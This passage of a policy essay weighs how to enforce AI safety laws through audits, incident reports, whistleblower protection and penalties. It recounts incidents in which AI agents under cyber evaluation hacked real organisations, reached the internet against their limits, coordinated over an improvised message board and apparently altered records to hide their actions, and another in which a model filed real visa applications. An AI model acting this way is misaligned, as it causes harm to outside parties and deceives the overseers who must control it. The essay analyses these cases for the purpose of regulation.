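OpenAI had missed earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. In terms of the three factors, people had full access and examined the problem, but didn't recognize how serious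 it was.

OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, where it found the three intrusions, the earliest from April. It disclosed them quickly, six days after finding them. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company admitted it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts.

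The review also missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of runs that the search had overlooked, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The search had therefore found at most three quarters of the intrusions, even though Anthropic owned all the records and wanted to find every intrusion. Four cases are far too few to estimate a reliable detection rate, but an enforcer should hesitate to assume that its own examinations would do better.

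Discovery depended heavily on luck and on earlier discoveries. Hugging Face's monitoring led to OpenAI's admission, which led to Anthropic's review, and preparing material for an outside evaluator revealed the last case. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been weaker, several of these incidents might still be unknown. The recorded delays also understate the problem, because they come only from incidents that someone eventually found.

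Long delays weaken deterrence even when the developer eventually pays. The launch advantage in the invented example lasts eight weeks, and OpenAI took almost that long just to find the Medicare intrusion. A developer could get the full benefit of an early launch before anyone outside knew there was something to investigate.

### Whether the law required a report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena concluded that those laws "arguably" would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

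The three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so they didn't apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

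Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the testing condition, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. They were less sure about the deception condition, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The catastrophic-risk condition looked hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

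The altered records that emerged in late August strengthen the case that there was deception, but they do little to show that the condition about catastrophe was met. California had already taken a position on 10 August, when an official in the governor's emergency services office said at a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

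OpenAI disclosed the attack to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but the disclosure doesn't by itself prove that European law required it. In the United States, Anthropic revealed in October that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, when it was supposed to fill in a practice form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for this. Three federal agencies also published incident practices that month, but these are voluntary.

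### Why detection may be easier than it looks

An enforcer of AI safety law has only a handful of companies to watch, whereas a tax office has millions of people. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes a portal where large developers must register before 1 January 2027, which will give New York's enforcer a list of them. The state's law, the RAISE Act, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. With so few companies, an enforcer could examine every major launch, which would bring the first factor close to one.

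Training on that scale also takes data centres, chips and electricity, and spending of that size is hard to hide. But an enforcer who spots a new data centre learns only who is able to build a powerful model, not whether the company tested the model properly.

Logs help more, because they let developers find unsafe actions after the fact. Anthropic could reconstruct in July what its models had done in April, and OpenAI could search billions of runs for actions that nobody had noticed at the time. Few burglaries leave comparable records. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, traced the Hugging Face attack message by message using about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. But OpenAI provided that access voluntarily and asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the earlier warning signs. Since August, several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve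 documents, which would at least keep the evidence from being lost.

Published safety frameworks give an examiner something to check against. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and California and New York now require large developers to publish one. If a framework specifies a test and when the company will run it, the examiner only has to ask for the result. A breach is much harder to prove if the company promises only "appropriate" testing.

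These advantages apply mainly to examination and finding in public launches. They do little to settle what counts as adequate safety, so an enforcer has more reason to be optimistic about examination and finding than about the third factor. For internal use, the enforcer should be pessimistic about examination too.

### What incident reports add

A reporting duty requires the developer to supply evidence against itself. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Members of the public can report suspected incidents too, and California's law provides for a similar channel, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

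New York's reporting deadline starts to run when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so. If such a rule had covered the Medicare intrusion, it would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion. A developer that monitors its models poorly may never learn of an incident, in which case the deadline never starts.

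Reports of serious harm also add little to p, because most violations don't cause any. In the invented example, skipping the test raises the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. A duty to report serious accidents could therefore prompt at most two more examinations for every 100 violations, and the enforcer would probably have heard about most of them anyway.

Near misses are more common than harmful incidents, and outsiders are less likely to know about them. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose safety and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. They also warn that if a duty to report covers only what a company finds in its own risk assessments, and nothing requires those assessments to be thorough, the company has a reason to look less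 closely.

Regular reports could partly offset the secrecy around internal use. California requires large developers to send the state recurring assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and New York will require a summary every three months. Developers write these reports themselves, so a developer willing to skip a test may also be willing to omit that from the report. Still, a false statement to the state is easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard, and the employees who draft the report will know the statement is false.

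### What whistleblowers add

Employees are well placed to reveal a skipped test, because the engineers who would have run it know that they didn't, whether or not the model ever harms anyone. More than 1,100 people who work on AI signed a petition in July asking the US government to support a way to deliberately slow development, so some are willing to take a public position on safety. But reporting an employer is much riskier than signing a petition with a thousand colleagues, so legal protection for whistleblowers matters.

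Whistleblower protection is patchy. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds whistleblower protection in most of the AI safety frameworks it compares, but not in New York's RAISE Act. So although New York will have a shorter reporting deadline than California, it will offer less protection to an employee who sees the company miss it. According to Tam's *United States*, Connecticut has taken a narrower approach, built around internal channels for reporting risks and protection for people who use them.

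A federal bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believed they were reporting a violation or a security weakness. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

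Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees are much more likely to report wrongdoing when they can be paid for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 study of large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed about 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Health-care companies do much of their business with the government, and an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The industries differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But the health-care figure may be too high for an AI law that only protects employees from retaliation.

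The effect on p can be large because examiners who have a tip also know where to look. In the invented example, suppose employees tip off the enforcer about 20 of every 100 violations, and routine audits reach half of the other 80. Examiners find the violation 80% of the time when they have a tip and 35% of the time in a routine audit. Tips then lead to 16 findings and audits to 14, which gives the 30 findings assumed at the start. If better protection doubled the number of tips to 40, they would lead to 32 findings, and audits of half the remaining 60 would add 10.5. With half of all findings still ending in a sanction, p would rise from 0.15 to about 0.21, and the penalty needed to deter would fall from $2 billion to about $1.4 billion. This calculation leaves the chance of a sanction after a finding unchanged, but an employee who could testify about who made the decision would probably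 raise it.

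## Setting how often and how deeply to audit

An enforcer has most control over the first two of the three chances that make up the detection probability, p. More audits raise the chance that someone examines a deployment, and deeper audits raise the chance that the examination finds the violation. In the invented example, the enforcer examines 60% of launches, finds half the violations in them and sanctions half of those it finds. The table shows how more audits, deeper audits, or both would change p and the smallest penalty that would offset the $300 million gain.

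| Launches audited (invented example) | Violations found when audited | p | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.15 | $2.0 billion |
| 100% | 50% | 0.25 | $1.2 billion |
| 60% | 90% | 0.27 | $1.1 billion |
| 100% | 90% | 0.45 | $0.7 billion |

Auditing the same share of launches as before but finding 90% of the violations in them deters violations slightly more than auditing every launch at the old depth. Auditing every launch takes two thirds more audits, so deeper audits are better value as long as each costs less than two thirds more.

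Neither change affects the chance that a finding leads to a sanction. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) cite data showing that only 1.3% of investigations by European data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. Some of those investigations presumably found nothing wrong, but an enforcer that fines so rarely should probably hire lawyers before adding auditors.

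### Whom to audit, and how often

An enforcer has the resources to audit every developer of the most powerful models and sample the smaller ones, but it still has to divide its effort between public launches and internal use. In the invented example, the chance of an examination was only 0.1 for internal use, so the necessary penalty was $12 billion. Raising that chance to 0.6 would cut the penalty to $2 billion. This reduction is far larger than any in the table, so additional audits should probably go to internal use first.

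An audit rarely covers everything at a company, which is one reason to repeat it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a formula for the chance that repeated partial audits catch a lasting fault. A company has n safeguards, and each audit checks m of them. An auditor who checks the faulty safeguard notices the fault with probability d, so one audit catches it with probability d × m/n. The chance that c audits in a row all miss it is (1 − dm/n)^c, and the chance that at least one of them catches it is

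1 − (1 − dm/n)^c.

In the book's illustration, auditors check 8 of 20 safeguards and notice 80% of the faults in those 8. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three yearly audits together have a 68.6% chance.

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that a regulator should get better at spotting faults in what it checks, or at choosing what to check, instead of hiring more auditors. Their own numbers don't quite support this. Auditors who never overlooked a fault would raise the chance that one audit catches a fault only to 0.40, while auditors of the original skill who checked all 20 safeguards would raise it to 0.80. The advice makes sense only if improving skill costs much less than increasing coverage, which, according to the book, will be the case once software does the checking.

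The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching a violation, and that the violation persists from one audit to the next. If the auditors have the same blind spot every year, three audits may catch no more than one. A missing control on access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may still be missing in the third year, but a developer that skips a pre-launch test does so once and has had its eight-week lead long before the second audit. To catch one-time violations like this, the enforcer should time audits to launches instead of the calendar.

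### What a deep audit needs to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits require more than black-box access, which only lets auditors send prompts to a model and read its answers. With white-box access, auditors can study the model's internal calculations and retrain it slightly, which can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting misses. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to information such as source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

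The most important kind of access depends on the violation. In the invented example, the skipped test would show up only in the test logs, the launch approval and the messages of the engineers who should have run it. An auditor who had all the model's weights but none of those records would miss it. To find out whether a safeguard works, an auditor has to attack the model, preferably both with and without the safeguard. The auditor also needs to be able to choose which records to see, which METR and Redwood Research could not do when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

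Even with good access, a test may give only a probable answer. Lin and colleagues work out how hard to audit in that case. Their subject is machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of someone's data from a trained model without training it again from scratch. Thorough unlearning makes the model perform worse, so a company that receives deletion requests is tempted to do it halfheartedly. The number ε (epsilon) measures how much influence may remain, with zero meaning complete removal. An auditor who runs m independent tests, and treats any failure as a violation, catches the company with probability

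1 − e^(−mε).

Each test costs k, and a violation brings in a fine F. An auditor who wants the most fine revenue after costs should run

(1/ε) × ln(F × ε / k)

tests, or none at all if F × ε is below k. Take a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, two values that the paper uses in its simulations. If ε is 0.1, the auditor runs about seven tests and catches the company half the time. If ε is 0.5, fewer than five tests are enough to catch it 90% of the time, and if ε is 1, three tests catch it 95% of the time. Flagrant violations need less testing because each test is more likely to expose them.

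So an enforcer shouldn't judge its auditors by how many tests they run. The formula also implies that an auditor won't test at all when ε is below 0.05, because the expected fine wouldn't cover the cost of testing. An auditor who cares about revenue will ignore violations that are hard to detect, however much harm they do.

More tests also mean more false alarms. Lin and colleagues note that testers commonly accept a false alarm rate of up to 5%. If auditors penalize a company for failing any one test, seven independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate would lead them to penalize 30% of innocent companies. Since wrongful penalties weaken deterrence, auditors should repeat a failed test before they report it. Tests on the same model may share errors, in which case running more of them adds less than the formula implies.

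### Random, targeted and predictable audits

Random checks are much better at finding widespread misconduct than a single lapse. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) analyses a scheme in which a company commits to a set of records in advance and later reveals a random sample of them, which limits how much confidential material the auditor sees. If the sample covers 10% of the records, the chance of picking at least one bad record is above 99% when 50 are bad, but only 10% when one is. A developer that routinely fabricates its test results would almost certainly be caught, but one that skipped a single test probably wouldn't be.

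*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about audits that check whether a company's staff still understand the research AI systems do for them. If a quarter of projects would fail the check, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, it would take 459 audits to have the same chance. The paper therefore suggests choosing some projects at random, to track trends, and others because of warning signs.

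Field evidence from India favours targeting inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories, assigning the extra inspections at random. Those factories complied only slightly more than the others. Inspections the regulator chose found more extreme polluters than the random ones did, and the researchers estimated that they reduced pollution three times as much per inspection.

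The Gujarat regulator already knew roughly which factories were dirty. A new AI regulator won't have that knowledge, and many of its warning signs will come from the developers. It makes sense to begin with a substantial share of random audits, which show how common violations are and which signs predict them, and to target more audits as the regulator learns. Tips from employees are worth acting on from the start.

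Timing matters too, because a developer can prepare for an audit that it expects. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors ran only one day in six, on a schedule that the government published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found about 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days. The gap was wider when an area risked breaking the legal limit. Local governments also issued more pollution warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they contributed to the gap.

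The average difference is small, but turning down a factory for a day is expensive. A developer could switch on a stricter filter for the week of an audit at little cost. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) sets out several schedules a regulator might use to counter this behaviour, including a single audit on a fixed date, an audit every third period, and audits in four random periods out of twelve. Another starts with two scheduled audits and switches to auditing every period once a suspicious result appears. Random dates help only if the developer doesn't learn them beforehand. An auditor can also sample logs from past months, when the developer can no longer change its behaviour, but the developer must not be able to edit those logs.

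### Why a higher fine may reduce audits instead of violations

The arithmetic so far assumes that the enforcer picks an audit rate and keeps to it, but an enforcer may audit less when it expects to find fewer violations. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a critique of Becker's approach on this possibility in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989). He contrasted a driver deciding whether to speed when police may be patrolling with someone deciding whether to go out when it may rain, because police respond to what people do and the weather doesn't.

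Game theorists call this an inspection game. A developer chooses whether to run the test, and a regulator chooses whether to audit, without either seeing the other's choice. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the regulator always audited, developers would run the test and the audits would waste money. If it never audited, developers would skip the test and auditing would become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that give the other no reason to change.

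In the invented example, a violator that the regulator audits has a one-in-four chance of a $2 billion penalty, so it expects to lose $500 million. A developer gains $300 million by skipping the test. It is indifferent between skipping the test and running it when the regulator audits 60% of launches, because 0.6 × $500 million is $300 million.

Suppose also that an audit costs the regulator $4 million, that the regulator values finding a violation at $40 million, and that an audit of a violator finds the violation half the time. If a share v of developers skip the test, an audit is worth v × 0.5 × $40 million to the regulator on average, which equals its cost when v is 20%. In equilibrium, then, the regulator audits 60% of launches and 20% of developers skip the test.

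If the penalty doubles to $4 billion, a violator under audit expects to lose $1 billion, so an audit rate of 30% is enough to make developers indifferent. But the penalty isn't part of the regulator's own calculation, so the share of violators stays at 20%. The higher penalty halves the number of audits and prevents no violations. Tsebelis (1990) derived this result for a wide range of conditions in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, and Agarwal and colleagues call it the "paradox of penalties".

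On this view, a legislature that wants fewer violations should change the regulator's incentives. In the invented example, halving the cost of an audit to $2 million would reduce the share of violators from 20% to 10%, and finding 90% of violations instead of half would reduce it to about 11%. Letting the regulator keep part of each fine would also remove the paradox, because a higher fine would then give it more reason to audit. But it would bring back the problem of auditors who look only where they expect to collect money.

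The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen replied in 1992. Their main objection, as Franckx (2002) recounts in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, was that the police can announce a policy and stick to it even when it no longer benefits them. In the invented example, a regulator that commits to auditing 61% of launches makes skipping the test unprofitable for everyone. If the penalty doubles, the regulator needs to commit to auditing only 31%. The higher penalty saves money on audits without allowing more violations, much as Becker said.

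In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis reached his original conclusion again with two more elaborate models. Franckx studied regulators that can't commit in advance and found that small changes in fines don't change how often violations occur, while large ones can move the parties to a different equilibrium. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds the game using British crime research, finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, but less reliably than rewards for obeying the law.

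A more recent reply, *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), models small populations, which makes it relevant to an industry with a handful of leading developers. Players in the model gradually adopt strategies that do well, and chance has more influence when there are few players. In a small population, chance can eliminate crime altogether, and high penalties make that more likely. When inspectors are extremely scarce, however, the penalty stops mattering and the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start. An AI regulator with only a few overworked auditors may be closer to that case.

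In practice, the dispute depends on whether the regulator can commit to an audit rate. This is hard because successful deterrence makes audits look pointless. Once every developer complies, each $4 million audit in the invented example finds nothing, which gives budget officials a reason to cut audits. If the audits stop, developers will notice. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a company can't observe whether its inspector has enough resources, so it judges by whether audits take place. A legislature can make the commitment more credible by writing the audit rate into law and funding the audits several years ahead.

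Lin and colleagues find that an auditor always does better by its own standards when it announces its audit rate than when it keeps the rate secret. But an auditor that puts enough weight on net revenue will announce a lower rate than it would have chosen in secret, and companies will then comply less. The paper's simulations show very large gains from announcing, but they use a tiny model that recognizes handwritten digits, so they are little guide to the size of the gains elsewhere.

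An experiment in Indonesia shows that credible, announced audits can change behaviour. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, the government told a randomly chosen group of villages that it would certainly audit theirs. Independent engineers later estimated what each road should have cost and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. Telling villages that they would be audited reduced the gap, or missing expenditure, by about eight percentage points, from almost 30%.

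So even a 100% audit rate did not prevent most of the losses. An audit that is certain to happen still deters only if it is likely to find something that leads to punishment. Officials in villages facing an audit also gave more project jobs to relatives, which suggests that some of the corruption moved to a form that was harder to penalize. AI developers could respond similarly by running every test on the auditor's list and spending less on safety work that isn't on it. Auditors can guard against this by changing part of the list each time.

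### Who should audit, and who should pay

Developers' own staff know the systems best and need no special access, but they may be reluctant to report what they find. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) separates the chance that an auditor catches a fault from the chance that the auditor reports it. It assumes, without measurements, that internal auditors report 60% of the faults they catch and that more independent ones report 90% or 100%. In the invented example, a 60% reporting rate would cut p from 0.15 to 0.09 and raise the necessary penalty from $2 billion to $3.3 billion.

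The paper also considers audits by AI agents. An agent built on the same family of models as the system under audit is likely to miss the same faults, which limits its value as a cheap way to audit more. In the paper's model, when such an agent does the checking and an internal team reports its findings, the chance of surfacing a fault that the company had missed is at most 5.9% for every kind of fault considered.

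An outside auditor may not be independent either, because the company it audits is often its customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in Gujarat that tested how much this matters. Factories had to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

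The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

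The same conflict of interest arises in AI. A developer that can choose its auditor has good reason to prefer a lenient one, and auditors have only a few developers to sell to. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, which could be financed by a levy on developers, should help for the same reasons as in Gujarat. Checking the auditors' work would be harder, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, while two teams measuring emissions from the same chimney should get roughly the same reading. Repeat checks would work best on matters of record, such as whether the developer ran a test and what the result was. The Gujarat experiment also can't show how well one of its changes would work alone, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

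In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how a government should pay private auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones. In their model, thorough auditors bear an extra cost of 1 and detect unsafe developers 60% of the time, while careless auditors detect nothing. Developers can see how thorough their auditor is before deciding how to act. If thorough auditing is enough to deter them, they act safely under a thorough auditor and unsafely under a careless one. The table shows what each auditor then earns if the government's payment is 1.2, as in the paper's main example.

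| Payment of 1.2 | Thorough auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe developer | −1.0 | 0 |
| Payment to every auditor, withdrawn if it misses an unsafe developer | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment gives auditors no reason to be thorough, because careless ones receive the same money and spend less. A bounty also fails, for a reason similar to the one behind Tsebelis's paradox. Developers behave well when the auditor is thorough, so a thorough auditor has nobody to catch and never collects, however large the bounty is. Only the payment that the government can withdraw makes thoroughness worthwhile, and it has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1.

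To withdraw a payment, the government has to discover violations that the auditor missed, so the scheme requires it to have its own way of detecting them. If it finds only half of what careless auditors miss, they keep half of their payments on average, and the payment in this example would have to be more than 2 instead of more than 1. The repeated measurements in Gujarat checked for missed violations on a sample, which is probably the most that an AI regulator could afford.

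Bova and colleagues also find that a government can pay auditors too much. A very high payment keeps them thorough even where accidents are so unlikely that slowing developers down is over-regulation. A direct government regulator with the same detection rate deters all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, where developers rush although they would all gain from being careful. Outside that zone, it over-regulates much more than private auditors do, because private auditors stop being thorough when it isn't profitable.

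How much over-regulation matters depends on who gets hurt. The basic calculation, like the one by Han and colleagues that it builds on, counts only the developers' payoffs. When the model adds large enough harm to outsiders, over-regulation is no longer an important concern, and higher payments and detection rates become easier to justify. The paper's example of substantial outside harm is 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology sooner. An enforcer should worry more about careless auditors than overzealous ones when a legislature has made the test compulsory to protect the public.

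### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois has passed a law that requires any company that builds the most powerful AI models and has annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review, and a company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to hire an auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflicts of interest. In its report, the auditor must judge whether the company substantially complies with the law and assess the company's internal controls.

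Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted version and a summary of the findings, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law also requires these companies to each write and follow a safety framework that addresses risks, including those of using their own models internally. Compliance audits should therefore cover internal use as well as public launches.

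Requiring an audit every year solves much of the commitment problem, because the audit takes place whether or not last year's found anything, and no official has to justify the expense. A yearly audit is less suited to deterring developers from skipping a test. A developer that launches in February might not face an auditor until the following winter, and an auditor who finds one missing test among many might still conclude that the company substantially complies.

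The larger weakness is that the developer hires the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. A ban on financial conflicts can exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but the auditor will still want to be hired again next year. Illinois could address this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers, who already pay fees when they register with the state. It could also send a second team to repeat part of a few audits each year. Without some such change, the state may receive every developer's report on time but learn little about which developers skipped a test. A developer that fails to obtain an audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation, which equals about four and a half hours of the early sales advantage in the invented example.

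## Setting the size and form of the penalty

The smallest penalty that deters is F = G / p. In the invented example, this is $300 million / 0.15 = $2 billion, a tenth of the developer's annual revenue. Facebook accepted a penalty on that scale in 2019, when it agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking earlier privacy commitments.

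The $2 billion doesn't all have to be a fine, because damages and lost sales count too. How much they add seems to depend on who is harmed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much from reputational damage as from all legal penalties combined. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found nothing similar for polluters, whose market value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties. False accounts hurt the investors a company depends on, while pollution mostly hurts people who don't do business with it. A developer whose untested model leaks its customers' data would probably lose customers. If the model harms only third parties, the legal penalty may have to make up nearly all of the $2 billion.

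### What the laws and bills would charge

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois's law has the same maximums and start date, but National Law Review reports that many of its duties, including the duty to follow a published safety framework, begin only in 2028.

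An amendment cut New York's maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Even $30 million would have been only 1.5% of the penalty needed in the invented example.

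Two American bills would allow daily penalties. The RAISE Act 2.0, which two New York legislators introduced in late October, would allow up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The bill was before the state senate's rules committee in early November, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. In Congress, a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would allow up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

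The European Union's maximum fine rises with the size of the company. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table applies these maximums to the invented example, treating the skipped test as one violation that lasts the full eight weeks.

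| Law or bill (invented example) | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine | Average fine at p = 0.15 | Share of the $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York and Illinois, first violation | California in force; the others start in January 2027 | $1 million | $0.15 million | 0.05% |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | Start in January 2027 | $3 million | $0.45 million | 0.15% |
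| Schatz–Warner bill | Proposed | $14 million | $2.1 million | 0.7% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation | Proposed | $56 million | $8.4 million | 2.8% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation | Proposed | $168 million | $25 million | 8.4% |
| EU AI Act | In force | $600 million | $90 million | 30% |

Only the European fine could deter this developer by itself, and only if the detection probability were at least 0.5. All the American fines are smaller than the gain, so they would not deter it even if detection were certain. The daily rates are small compared with the developer's gain of about $5.4 million a day. With a detection probability of 0.15, a daily fine would have to be about $36 million to deter the developer.

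A maximum of 10% of turnover would allow the full $2 billion, and EU competition law has used that ceiling for decades.

### How to count violations

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes the fine depend on the severity of the violation but doesn't say how to count violations that continue. A developer that ignores its own framework for eight weeks might have committed one violation or 56. The act charges $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, so the lack of a daily penalty here was apparently deliberate. If an enforcer could count every lapse separately, it would take 668 violations for the fines to reach $2 billion.

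The RAISE Act 2.0 would settle part of this by charging for each day of each violation. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. The total fine depends as much on what stops the count as on the daily rate. A developer that launched early and ran the missing test alongside the launch could stop the count after 56 days. If nobody ran the test and the enforcer found out two years later, a repeat violator could owe almost $2.2 billion for skipping one test. Daily counting also helps offset slow detection, since the fine grows while the violation stays hidden.

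In other federal proposals, small differences in wording can greatly change the penalty. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S.2938, would fine violators "not less than $1,000,000 per day", according to the copy on congress.wiki, so a court could set a higher fine. Press accounts of what appears to be one House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, differ. Roll Call describes liability of up to $1 million per day, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives $1 million per violation. In the invented example, the daily rate would produce a penalty of up to $56 million, and the per-violation rate would produce $1 million.

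None of the federal bills looked close to passing in the autumn. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. A federal law could lower the total penalty a developer faces by replacing several state fines with one federal fine. The House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, and Senate negotiators have discussed blocking states from enforcing some of their own rules.

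### Why some developers can't pay

A penalty larger than a developer's total assets deters no more than one equal to them. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause spends too little on precautions and takes on too much risky activity.

The legal standard can affect whether a developer runs a safety test. Suppose the invented developer can pay at most $12 billion, an accident would do $50 billion of harm, and running the test lowers the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. Under strict liability, a developer pays for an accident however careful it was. Running the test then reduces its expected payment by 2% of $12 billion, or $240 million. That is less than the $300 million it gains by skipping the test, so it skips it. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing. Running the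 test then removes the entire 3% risk of having to pay, which is worth $360 million, so the developer runs it. Shavell shows that negligence can sustain careful behaviour at levels of wealth where strict liability no longer does. Negligence loses this advantage if courts can't tell whether the developer took care, which may often be the case for AI.

Ability to pay varies widely among developers. A fine of $2 billion is a tenth of the invented company's annual revenue but four years' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. For internal use, where the detection probability was only 0.025, the necessary penalty of $12 billion would take everything the developer in the last paragraph could pay. Revenue can also overstate ability to pay, because a developer that sells $20 billion of services may spend more than that on computing. A start-up may have raised billions before selling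 anything, so a fine set as a percentage of its turnover would be almost nothing. The European minimum of €15 million reduces this problem only slightly. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) explains that the act would cover developers that have spent over $1 billion on their models within three years, which would at least bring such start-ups under the law.

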